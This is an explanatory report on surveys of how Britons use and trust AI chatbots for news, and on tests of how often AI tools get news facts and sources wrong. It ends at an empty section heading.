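People also come across AI in places where it would be even harder to decide what to report. Simon and colleagues found that 25% of people had encountered it on their devices and 21% on social media or messaging apps, while 49% had seen an AI feature on a news site or app. The BBC, for example, has tried short "at a glance" summaries that its journalists produce with AI. Someone reading one is getting news from the BBC and also reading text that AI helped to write. Ofcom's question about AI apps and services doesn't seem aimed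 at this, and most readers would presumably tick only the BBC.

### Why a bigger sample would not close the gap

Sampling error can't explain the gap. Ofcom interviewed 5,397 people, and 21% said they used AI for news. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 5,397), or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a range of about 20% to 22%. If Ofcom repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share.

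Weighting makes the margin of error somewhat wider. If it made the 5,397 interviews only as informative as 3,000 from a random sample, the margin would be 1.5 points and the range would be 19.5% to 22.5%, still far from the Digital News Report's figure.

But this margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not errors from people misunderstanding the question or misremembering. If Ofcom put the same question to 50,000 people, the margin would shrink to about a third of a point, but the difference from the Digital News Report would remain. A questionnaire's design can have a much larger effect, as when ITV's reported news audience jumped 16 points after Ofcom's redesign.

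Changing the period from a week to a month could raise 4% to somewhere between 7% and 11%. The remaining 10 to 14 points needed to reach 21% would have to come from the broader definition of news, the specific mention of AI apps, search summaries, and possibly error in the original 4%. Any of these could plausibly add several points. Nobody can say how much each contributes, because the surveys differ in all of these ways at once.

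Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 4% is closer to the share of people who deliberately turn to a chatbot for news in an ordinary week, while the 21% is closer to the share who got any kind of news from any AI tool, even once, in a month. The weekly figure would be more useful to a publisher worried about losing daily readers, and the monthly figure to a regulator who wants to know how many people AI-written news can reach.

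### Britain beside other countries

Comparisons between countries are safest within a single survey, where everyone answers the same question. In the Digital News Report, which covers Britain and other countries, Britons use AI for news less than half as much as other people. Comparing Ofcom's 21% with that report's global figure of 10% would wrongly suggest that Britons use it twice as much.

The global average slightly overstates the difference. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the Digital News Report's samples represent younger English speakers rather than the whole population. Younger people are more likely to use chatbots for news: across all markets, 17% of the youngest age group do, compared with 5% of the oldest. But those countries are only four of the 48 markets. If each of their figures were ten points too high and every market counted equally, the average would be less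 than one point too high.

Britons' news habits, rather than a lack of access to AI, seem to explain the country's low figure. More than half of UK adults use AI tools for some purpose, according to Ofcom's media literacy survey, and Britons see AI search answers more often than people in most of the other countries in the 2025 comparison. The Reuters Institute found that most of the recent growth in chatbot use for news came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already relied more on social media and other platforms for news. In the UK, established broadcasters and newspapers still dominate, and a comparatively large number of people go directly to their sites. People who open the BBC News app out of habit have less need for a chatbot to tell them what has happened.

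US figures suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. Tobitt reported that use of chatbots for news was flat there too over the year to early 2026. Yet by late summer 2026, 49% of Americans were using AI every week, and 35% were using it to get information. People can evidently take up AI quickly for other purposes while few report using it for news, at least when the survey asks about news in the narrower sense.

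Despite their different totals, the surveys show some of the same patterns. People aged 25 to 34 have the highest use of AI for news in Ofcom's survey and the largest increase in the Digital News Report, at four points. Both surveys also link AI with heavy news use, though Ofcom could show this only for age groups. The Digital News Report compares individuals, and its result for news lovers suggests that AI attracts people who already follow a lot of news, unless some respondents just tick more boxes than others.

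### Why the figure shows no trend

A caption in Ponsford's article describes AI apps as a "growing source of news in the UK" and attributes this to Ofcom. They may well be growing, but Ofcom's survey can't show it. Ofcom asked about AI for the first time in 2026, so it has no earlier figure to compare with the 21% it found.

The Digital News Report has British figures for two consecutive years, and they show no growth. But the shares it reports are so small that a survey of this size can miss a large proportional increase. If the true share had risen from 3% to 5%, the number of users would have grown by two thirds, yet the Institute would regard a two-point change as too small to interpret.

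The strongest evidence of growth is the six-country average, which rose by three points in each of the past two years. The share doubled between 2024 and 2025 and then rose by half, so growth slowed in proportional terms. Weekly use of AI for any purpose also rose, from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. These trends make some increase in news use in Britain likely, but this is an inference from other figures and Ofcom did not measure it.

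Ofcom's next results will provide the first comparison, if the question stays the same. Readers will still need to check the months, because Ofcom now plans to interview all year round. If AI use keeps rising, interviews from later in the year will produce higher figures than those from the winter before, and a summer World Cup or election could change what people ask about. The fairest test of growth would compare November to March with the same months a year later.

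## What do people use AI for when they follow the news, and do they trust it?

People mostly use chatbots for news about stories they have already come across. In the Digital News Report 2026, the most common use was asking a follow-up question, which 42% of people who use chatbots for news had done. The Reuters Institute asked about this in 45 of its 48 markets, and respondents could choose more than one use.

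| What people do | Share of those who use chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| Ask a follow-up question about the news | 42% |
| Get the latest news | 35% |
| Get a summary | 34% |
| Ask how reliable a news source is | 33% |
| Make news easier to understand | 30% |

Getting the latest news is the only one of these uses in which the chatbot replaces a bulletin or a front page. For the others, people usually start with an article, a headline or something a friend has told them. Someone who reads that interest rates have gone up might ask what that means for a mortgage with two years left, a question no newspaper article could answer for every reader.

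Summarising ranks first in the UK, as it does in Canada, but the British result is based on only about 80 people, if 4% of about 2,000 respondents use chatbots for news. In a random sample of that size, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Summarising may well be the favourite use in Britain, but follow-up questions could have ranked first if a handful of people had answered differently.

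Asking follow-up questions was the top use in 33 of the 45 markets. In Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators, the top use was getting the news. Asking about the reliability of a source ranked highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score poorly for press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Each of these samples of users is small too, but the apparent link to local conditions is easier to believe because it appears in several countries. Converting news into another format, such as text into video, did not make the top three in any market.

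### Why they choose AI

The Digital News Report also asked these users for their reasons. The most common was wanting more depth or explanation (42%), followed by AI being faster than other ways of getting news (39%). About a third cited each of four other reasons: summaries of complicated stories, feeling they could get an answer to any question, combining stories from different outlets, and translation. Fewer said they preferred dealing with a chatbot (23%) or that it was the first place they went for most things (24%).

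People can turn to a chatbot for both depth and speed. A reader who wants to know how a dispute over fishing rights began could ask one question and read a few paragraphs, instead of searching for background articles and skimming three of them.

Speed has a larger lead in the Reuters Institute's other survey, the Generative AI and News Report 2026. Simon, who describes the systems as "friction-reducing machines", reports that 64% of people chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and 56% chose being able to interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

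The 21% figure shows that few people use AI because they think it is more accurate than the alternatives. The other 79% don't necessarily consider AI unreliable, because choosing the answer meant rating AI above other sources. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is exactly as reliable as the BBC would have no reason to choose that answer.

### Who they are

People who use chatbots for news tend to be more interested in news than most. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 38% of them are "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. Among people who are extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. Use is also above average among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the Institute attributes to their greater interest in news.

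In the Reuters Institute's 2026 podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news*, Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, explains that using a chatbot for news takes effort because people have to open it and type something in. Someone with little interest in politics is unlikely to do that to find out about the Budget.

Although 38% of people who use chatbots for news are news lovers, most follow the news only moderately or casually. The Institute's description of chatbot news users as "power news consumers" fits the group's average better than it fits most of its members.

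On average, though, they use more outlets and more kinds of media than other people, and they are more open to individual journalists and influencers. AI is therefore usually an addition to their other sources, as Ofcom also found for online intermediaries in general. Ofcom defines news more broadly than the Digital News Report does, so its 21% probably includes more people with little interest in news than the report's 4% does.

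### Three different questions about trust

Survey figures for trust in AI and news range from 6% to 72%, and much of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. Some asked whether people trust news that reaches them through AI, such as newspaper reports passed on by a chatbot. Others asked about news written by AI, which could appear on a newspaper's own website. Others asked people who had used AI whether they trusted its answers.

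| What the question was about | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News from AI chatbots | All respondents, worldwide | 20% trust it |
| News from AI chatbots | All respondents, UK | 6% trust it |
| News from AI chatbots | Chatbot users, worldwide | 44% trust it |
| News from AI chatbots | Non-users, worldwide | 17% trust it |
| News written by AI | UK adults | 56% trust it less than news written by people |
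| Answers they got when using AI for news | People who use AI for news, nine countries | 72% trust them |

Comfort with AI-made news is different from trust in it. People can believe an article is accurate and still be uncomfortable that no reporter wrote it, perhaps because they worry about jobs or about who would answer for a mistake. Even specialists confuse the two. *What the public wants*, a guide for newsrooms on journalism.co.uk, gives a figure for how comfortable people are with AI-made news, then in the same sentence calls the matching figure for human-made news "trust".

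All of these figures measure people's opinions, not how trustworthy anything is. The Reuters Institute makes the same point about its trust scores for news brands.

### News that comes through AI

Ofcom asked people to rate different ways of getting news for trustworthiness, accuracy and impartiality. Television, radio and print generally did best. Social media and video-sharing platforms got the lowest ratings, and AI services got the second lowest. Among online options, the highest ratings went to aggregators such as Apple News, which Ofcom notes mainly send people to traditional news providers.

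What AI's poor score means depends on who rated it. If only people who get news from AI rated it, the score came from its own users, who tend to judge it most favourably. If everyone rated it, much of the score came from people with little or no experience of it.

Opinions of older media have changed slowly. Ofcom found that ratings for news on television and social media were much the same in 2025 as in 2018, while those for printed newspapers rose from about six in ten to seven in ten. No such record exists for AI yet, and opinions of something so new could change faster.

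The Digital News Report found that 20% of people worldwide trust news from AI chatbots and 22% trust news on social media, a gap too small to be meaningful under the Institute's two-point rule. In Ireland, the same survey found 14% for chatbots, 16% for social media and 31% for search engines, according to eolas Magazine.

Only 6% of Britons trust chatbots for news, the lowest share in any market. Their scepticism about news in general explains only a small part of this. Trust in news overall is 30% in the UK, down five points in a year, compared with 37% worldwide. If the ratio of trust in chatbots to trust in news overall were the same in the UK as elsewhere, about 16% of Britons would trust chatbots. Britons are also very wary of online news, with 73% saying they distrust news on social media and 77% concerned about fake news and misinformation.

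The small number of British users only partly explains the low figure, because British non-users also trust chatbots less than non-users worldwide. If all of the 4% who use chatbots for news trusted them, about 2% of non-users would also have to trust them to bring the total to 6%. If none of the users did, the share among non-users would be just over 6%. So between 2% and 6% of British non-users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users worldwide. The Institute suggests that media coverage of AI probably influences how far people trust it. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why Britain is such an extreme case.

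By Ofcom's monthly figure, far more Britons get news from AI than say they trust it. Ofcom found that 21% of adults had used AI for news in the past month, while 6% in another survey said they trust news from chatbots. Even if all of the 6% were among the 21%, 15% of adults would have used AI for news without saying they trust it. The two surveys are too different for this to be a precise estimate, and people who don't say they trust chatbots may have no opinion rather than distrust them. The Reuters Institute finds the same pattern with social media, where people rate the news as less trustworthy but keep using it because it is convenient.

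### News written by AI

Ofcom also found that 56% of UK adults trust news written by AI less than news written by people, as 张 reported. A second Ofcom survey, on media literacy, gave nearly the same result. Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers, puts the figure at 57%.

These are comparisons, so they don't show how much people trust either kind of article. The 56% could include someone who trusts human journalists completely and AI almost as much, as well as someone who distrusts both but distrusts AI slightly more. The other 44% must include people who see no difference or have no view, as well as any who prefer AI. In the media literacy survey Ofcom published in 2025, 52% of adults who had heard of AI were more likely to trust an article by a person, 15% were more likely to trust one by AI, and about a third chose neither.

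The Generative AI and News Report found that 12% of people across nine countries, including the UK, were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Abu-Fadel (2026) also highlights this result in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. According to Simon and colleagues, only 19% were comfortable with news made by AI with some human oversight, while 67% were comfortable with news made entirely by people. The 2025 survey also found 12% for news made entirely by AI, and 62% for news made by people. It covered only six countries, so the rise to 67% may reflect the three added later.

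Abu-Fadel's headline overstates the 12% figure by using the word "reject". People who aren't comfortable with something may be neutral or undecided, and Simon notes that many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy. Many are also judging something they have rarely knowingly seen. In the week before the survey, only 24% had noticed a label saying content was made with AI, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary on a news site or app.

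Human checking only raises the figure from 12% to 19%, which is a problem for publishers who hope that promising it will win readers over. Most people seem to want a person to do the work. Their doubts may also have as much to do with news organisations as with AI. Simon and colleagues found that the public is optimistic about the use of AI by scientists, health services and AI companies, but pessimistic about its use by governments, politicians, social media and news media. They link the pessimism to a perception that these groups are dishonest. If that is right, a newspaper that readers already distrust would gain little by telling them that its editors check what the AI writes.

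Someone can answer questions about AI-written news and chatbots differently without being inconsistent. A person who asks ChatGPT to shorten a *Guardian* article may assume the facts come from the *Guardian* and only the wording is new. The same person may object to the *Guardian* publishing an article that no reporter worked on.

### Answers people have used

Trust is much higher when people are asked about answers they got themselves. Among those who had used AI for news, 72% trusted the answers, and the shares were similar for factual questions (75%) and advice (76%). Simon reports that only small minorities expressed distrust.

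That 72% is well above the 44% of chatbot users in the Digital News Report who trust news from chatbots. The surveys cover different countries, but the wording probably matters more. People asked about news from chatbots in general are likely to think of stories they have heard about invented facts, while people asked about the answers they received are likely to remember a conversation that seemed to go well. Trust in journalism differs in a similar way. In Ireland, 51% trust the news they consume, but only 42% trust most news. That gap is 9 points, compared with 28 for chatbots, so the wording may not explain all of the difference.

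The 72% is also a share of a small group. If about 9% of people use AI for news in a given week, those who use it and trust the answers are 6% to 7% of the population.

### Why users trust AI more than non-users do

Worldwide, 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. "Users" here must mean people who use chatbots for news, not everyone who uses ChatGPT for anything, because the published figure for everyone is 20%. The average would be 19.7% if users were 10% of people, and higher if they were a much larger share.

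One explanation, which the Reuters Institute leans toward, is that people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it for news. The institute found that countries with more trust in chatbots also have more people using them for news, and that this relationship is considerably stronger than for social media. People often come across news on Facebook without looking for it, whether or not they trust it, but they rarely ask a chatbot about the news unless they expect a useful answer.

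People may need to trust AI before they use it for news, even though only a small share (21%) choose it for its reliability. Similarly, people take a taxi because it is quicker than walking, and few would mention the brakes as a reason, but they wouldn't get in if they thought the brakes might fail.

Another explanation is that using AI builds trust. People ask a few questions, the answers look sensible, and they become more confident. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same results. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 use chatbots for news. At the worldwide rates, 44 of them trust chatbots, as do 153 of the other 900. Perhaps 197 people trusted chatbots from the start, and 22% of them began using chatbots for news, compared with 7% of everyone else. Or perhaps only 170 people trusted chatbots at the start, trust made no difference to who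 began using them for news, and 27 users came to trust them after trying them.

The two explanations predict different trends over time. If using AI builds trust, trust should rise as more people use it. Ofcom reported in 2025 that AI was no more trusted than in 2023, although the share of adults using it had grown from 23% to 31%. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because even if using AI raised trust by 27 points, the gap between users and non-users, eight more users in every hundred adults would raise the average by only about two points, which a survey could easily miss.

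The following year provides a better test. Use rose from 31% to 54%, which on the same assumption should have raised trust by about six points, but the share who trust AI-written news less than human-written news also rose, from 52% to 57%. This is evidence against the idea that use strongly builds trust. It isn't decisive, because Ofcom changed the survey's method between the two years, and people can become more confident in a chatbot's answers without wanting AI to write the news.

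Britain offers some support for the idea that trust comes before use. Between 2% and 6% of British non-users trust news from chatbots, far fewer than elsewhere, and Britain also has the lowest use. Non-users' low trust can't come from using chatbots for news, but it could explain why so few of them start. Or something else, such as hostile press coverage or a strong attachment to the BBC, may keep both trust and use low.

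Users may also trust AI because they seldom check it and so don't notice its mistakes, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the Digital News Report, fewer than half (42%) of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds more responsible. But chatbot users who click through are more likely to do so to verify the news or learn more about the source than people who click through from search engines or social media. The third of users who ask a chatbot how reliable a source is are also checking in a way, but this depends on the chatbot being right.

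A one-off survey can test part of this by comparing users who check answers with users who don't. If checking reveals mistakes, those who check often should trust AI less. But people who already distrust AI probably check more, so the same difference could appear even if nobody found an error.

Simon and colleagues tested respondents' knowledge of AI with 52 true-or-false statements, though each person answered only some of them. People who knew more about AI had heard of more AI tools. But among people equally aware of the tools, those who knew more used and trusted AI slightly less, because they knew more about its limitations.

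The gap in trust between users and non-users may also grow because disappointed people stop using AI for news. Someone who gave up on chatbots after getting a wrong election date now counts as a non-user, and their distrust lowers the non-users' average. The remaining users are those who were satisfied, so trust among users could be high even if using AI had made nobody more trusting.

Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people over time and recording how much they trusted AI before they began using it for news. The Reuters Institute surveys a different sample each year, so its results show how the average changes but not which people changed their minds. Researchers could get a clearer answer from an experiment in which they ask a random half of a group of non-users to use a chatbot for news for three months, then compare the two halves' trust.

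## How does an AI tool answer a question about the news, and how often is it wrong?

Most people who use AI for news trust the answers they get. Whether that trust is justified depends partly on how the tools produce those answers. A chatbot that looks up this morning's reports makes different mistakes from one that relies only on its training.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone in Leeds asked a chatbot in the summer of 2026 whether shops could still sell disposable vapes. The right answer would be no, because the UK banned their sale on 1 June 2025.

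The model starts by producing either an answer or a request for a web search. It was trained on text up to a certain date and has no information about later events unless it searches for it. If that date fell before the ban on disposable vapes and the model doesn't search, it may well answer that shops can sell them. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake when the BBC tested it in early 2025, naming Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland after both had left office, according to the technology news site DIGIT.

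Chatbots answer questions about the news much more accurately when they can search the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. When the researchers switched off web search for the English-language questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The chatbots still picked the right answer out of five 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is probably because much of each day's news concerns people and disputes that were already in the news when developers trained the models.

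If the model uses a search engine, it writes a query, such as "disposable vape ban UK shops", and the engine returns a list of pages. The list might include the government's guidance, a BBC report, a 2024 newspaper article about the planned ban and a vape retailer's blog. A tool that relies on the blog or the old article can get the law wrong even if it repeats the page accurately.

AI tools can also cite fake sources. Full Fact (2026), a UK fact-checking charity, asked several models whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had expressed concerns about the mayor's policies. The links it gave as evidence led to fake news articles.

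Most mistakes come from the search. Of the 1,497 errors that Suzgun and colleagues examined, 39% occurred because the chatbot found too little relevant material, and 33% because it found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians' share of the world's merchant seafarers at 7%, but the chatbot took its answer from English-language sources that gave 10% to 12%. The researchers used three language models to categorize the errors, and all three gave the same category for only 55% of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

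Chatbots most often failed to find the right material on very local events and on people whom few outlets cover. A chatbot is therefore more likely to be wrong about a planning dispute in Harrogate than about the Budget.

Some of the pages in the list may also be off limits. A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. The BBC does this to stop AI companies from copying its articles, but not every company complies. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited it in 0.2%, and Anthropic's Claude never did.

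A tool that can't open the BBC's report on vapes has to use another outlet's version, which may leave out a detail, such as whether the ban covers buying as well as selling. But a tool doesn't always need the original. Claude answered 90% of the test's questions correctly, even though they all came from BBC articles.

Next, the software copies passages from the pages it could open into the prompt, which is the text the model works from. The prompt also contains the user's question and the company's instructions. The passages may disagree. For example, one might describe the government's plan for a ban, another the current law, and a third the rules in Scotland. A model can easily attach a fact to the wrong date or place. In a separate benchmark, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, several chatbots presented rules that applied in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

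The model then writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing what is likely to come next given the prompt. This process doesn't guarantee exact copying, so the model can slightly alter a minister's quotation or merge two people's remarks. In the BBC's early 2025 study, 13% of the quotations that AI tools took from BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). Figures can change too. Suzgun and colleagues found a distance of 35.76 km rounded to 40 km. But misreading the right source accounted for only 3% of all errors.

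Finally, the tool attaches links. In some products the model writes the source markers, and in others separate software matches sentences to pages. Either way, the linked page may not support the sentence.

Several of these errors can occur in one answer. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, includes Gemini's reply to a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini treated a satirical segment on Radio France as a serious source and added words to a quotation from it. The link in the reply led to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study also lists links that AI tools have made up.

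The February 2026 test of six chatbots found no significant relationship between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right.

Search Engine Journal reports that in the EBU and BBC study, Gemini misdescribed changes to the law on disposable vapes. The broadcasters collected answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The ban on disposable vapes began on 1 June, so an answer that was correct on 31 May could be wrong the next day.

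### When Google shows a summary

Google's AI Overviews also combine search with a language model, but Google decides which searches get one. The Reuters Institute found that Google leaves them out of UK searches about the latest news but shows them for background questions. The policy makes some sense, because AI tools are less reliable on stories that are still changing. When the EBU and BBC asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers had a significant problem, not counting problems with sources. When they asked how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup, 9% did.

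But some background questions were almost as difficult as breaking news. Answers about how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs had significant problems 46% of the time, and people might look that up weeks after the announcement. Restricting summaries of breaking news wouldn't necessarily prevent those mistakes.

The restriction also applies only to summaries in search results. Someone who asks Gemini the same breaking-news question will probably still get an answer. Gemini often declined to answer in 2024, when the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots on 100 questions about that year's UK general election. By mid-2025, the EBU and BBC counted only 17 refusals among 3,113 questions to four AI tools.

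### Tests from 2026

The newest results suggest that chatbots have become fairly good at rejecting well-known falsehoods but still make frequent mistakes with details.

In August 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test on foreign propaganda. They put 30 questions based on false stories to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

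A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) had found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% in 2024. The two tests used different questions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* also points out that chatbots begin to cite corrections as reliable reporting appears, so a chatbot that repeats a false claim at first may no longer do so two weeks later.

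Full Fact has tested AI tools on British stories. In a trial that began in February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about a claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact check of it, then asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them in answers given before the fact check was published. Grok, for example, wrongly denied that Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales, and one Gemini model attributed to City of York Council statements about flags that the council had not published.

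The chatbots often corrected themselves once a fact check was online. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model had treated a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, but later changed their answers. Sometimes the corrected answer contained a new mistake. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he wasn't the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. Its reporters also chose claims that were already misleading people. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video, so the trial is better evidence of how well AI tools identify images than of how well they explain the news.

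OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used an API, a connection meant for software developers, instead of the apps and websites most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. These are fair points about the method, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. By then the chatbot could draw on published fact checks, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

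For its benchmark, Full Fact asked chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The weaknesses included presenting outdated policies and figures as current, which could matter to someone checking what they are entitled to.

Two larger tests provide error rates. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) put 3,135 political questions to four chatbots that could search the web. Nearly half of the questions came from places such as Reddit and social media. Experts or AI wrote the rest and made some of them deliberately tricky. An AI judge split each answer into factual claims and checked them. Suzgun and colleagues asked 2,100 questions from six of the BBC's regional services over 14 days in February. The table shows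 results for products that appear in both tests.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers about same-day news, February 2026 | Answers with at least one false claim, May 2026 | Individual claims that were false, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.0% (GPT-5) | 8.9% (GPT-5.5) | 0.9% |
| Gemini | 6.3% (3 Pro) | 24.6% (3.1 Pro) | 3.1% |
| Claude | 9.6% (4.5 Sonnet) | 41.1% (Opus 4.7) | 4.3% |
| Grok | 5.0% (Grok 4) | 42.9% (4.3) | 3.6% |

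ChatGPT was the least accurate of these four in February and the most accurate in May, while Grok went from best to worst. The companies had released new models in between, but the tests also measured different things. In February, a chatbot had to find one detail from a recent article and choose it from a list. In May, it wrote a full answer, which failed if it contained a single false claim. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a chatbot.

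Longer answers have more chances to go wrong. About 96% of Claude's claims were true, but its answers averaged 17 claims, so two in five answers still included a false one. Claude made these errors even though its sources scored highest for quality, well ahead of ChatGPT's. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of answers across all four chatbots contained an error.

The AI judge also made mistakes. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that it had marked false but other experts had marked true. Taking that review into account, Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of its "false" verdicts were correct or at least defensible. If the other 15% were spread evenly, Grok's 43% would fall no lower than about 36%. However, the experts' rules reserved "false" for clear contradictions, so an answer could leave out something important and still pass.

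The chatbots averaged 88% accuracy in February, but they would probably do worse in ordinary use because the questions were multiple choice. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 87% with them and about 71% without. However, all the questions were about details such as exact figures, names and places, and many people who ask about the news want something more general.

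Chatbots did far worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in questions about US and Canadian news. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche, but the article described the nine people who died. The right response was to choose "insufficient information" or otherwise avoid the false detail. The four chatbots in this part of the test scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

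That test used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, which the researchers wrote to mislead. But people do misremember the news, and someone who asks why the chancellor raised a tax that she froze could get a confident explanation of an increase that never happened. The results may differ from those of the NPR test because reliable outlets had already reported on the propaganda stories, while nobody had published a correction of a detail that the researchers had just made up.

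### The broadcasters' studies of 2025

The most widely quoted figures come from an older study, the BBC's of February 2025. Journalists with expertise in each subject rated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC gave the four tools access to its website for the study and asked them to use its articles where possible, according to Owen (2025). The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% contained factual errors that the tool had introduced.

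The EBU and BBC then repeated the exercise with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. They judged each answer on its accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and whether the tool had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least one issue, significant or minor, in 81%.

Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and missing context at 14%. Several tools, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, named Francis as pope after his death, according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*.

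| AI tool | Any significant issue | Significant issue with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini considerably raised the overall share of answers with a significant issue, which would have been about 34% without it. Its answers often named a broadcaster as a source without linking to the material, or included links that didn't support the answer.

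The BBC rated answers in both studies, and the share it found to have a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The studies aren't directly comparable, and different questions could explain part of the fall, but it is large enough to suggest that the tools had improved within a few months.

### Objections to the 2025 studies

The journalists who rated the answers work for organisations that could lose audiences to AI tools. DW, the German broadcaster, which took part in the larger study, reports that EBU members are also pressing regulators to enforce existing laws and that the EBU has joined a campaign aimed at AI companies. These interests may make the journalists quicker to call a borderline problem significant.

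Even without such an interest, people often disagree about these judgements. When Wilde and colleagues asked specialists to decide whether individual claims were true, the specialists' agreement scored 0.39, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to apply the rules, such as how much evidence would justify a statement about "most states".

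But bias can't explain all of the results. Some answers, such as who was pope in June 2025, can be checked without relying on a broadcaster. The BBC also reported the improvement in its own ratings, and NPR, one of the 22 broadcasters, later published the test in which chatbots did better than search engines. Forum AI, which is not a news publisher, found false claims in 30% of answers from newer models. The broadcasters' figure for accuracy was lower, at 20%, but they counted only significant problems, while Forum AI counted any false claim.

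The choice of questions is a more serious difficulty. The broadcasters chose the 30 questions from real ones that audiences had asked. Problem rates ranged from 9% for the World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, so a different selection could have produced a much higher or lower average. The 45% figure applies to those 30 questions and isn't an estimate of how often AI is wrong about news in general.

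Each question also began with an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most people presumably don't include. This extra task may have increased the number of sourcing problems, since a correct answer could still credit the wrong organisation.

Another complaint is that the broadcasters tested free versions, when paid ones may be better. They chose free versions because most people are likely to use them. That was sensible for a study of the public's experience, but the results can't show what the best available models could do. NewsBench ran each model with settings that allow more time for reasoning, and the models still made errors.

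The 45% covers answers with a "significant issue", which includes missing or misleading sources as well as factual errors. Many people have misread it as the share of answers that were false, but the 20% for accuracy is closer to that. The broadcasters had good reason to count sources, since readers can't check an answer without useful links, but a correct answer with a bad link does less harm than a wrong one.

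Finally, the studies did not compare AI with anything else. Newspapers make mistakes too, and a person who searches Google may click on a poor article or misunderstand a good one. The NPR and NewsGuard test did include search engines, which did worse than chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned about as much from AI as from searching for themselves. So people who use a chatbot instead of a search engine may be no less well informed. Neither result covers someone who would otherwise have read a full BBC article. Comparing AI with news articles would require journalists to rate human-written articles and AI answers on the same questions without knowing which was which.

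### The tools Britons used in 2026

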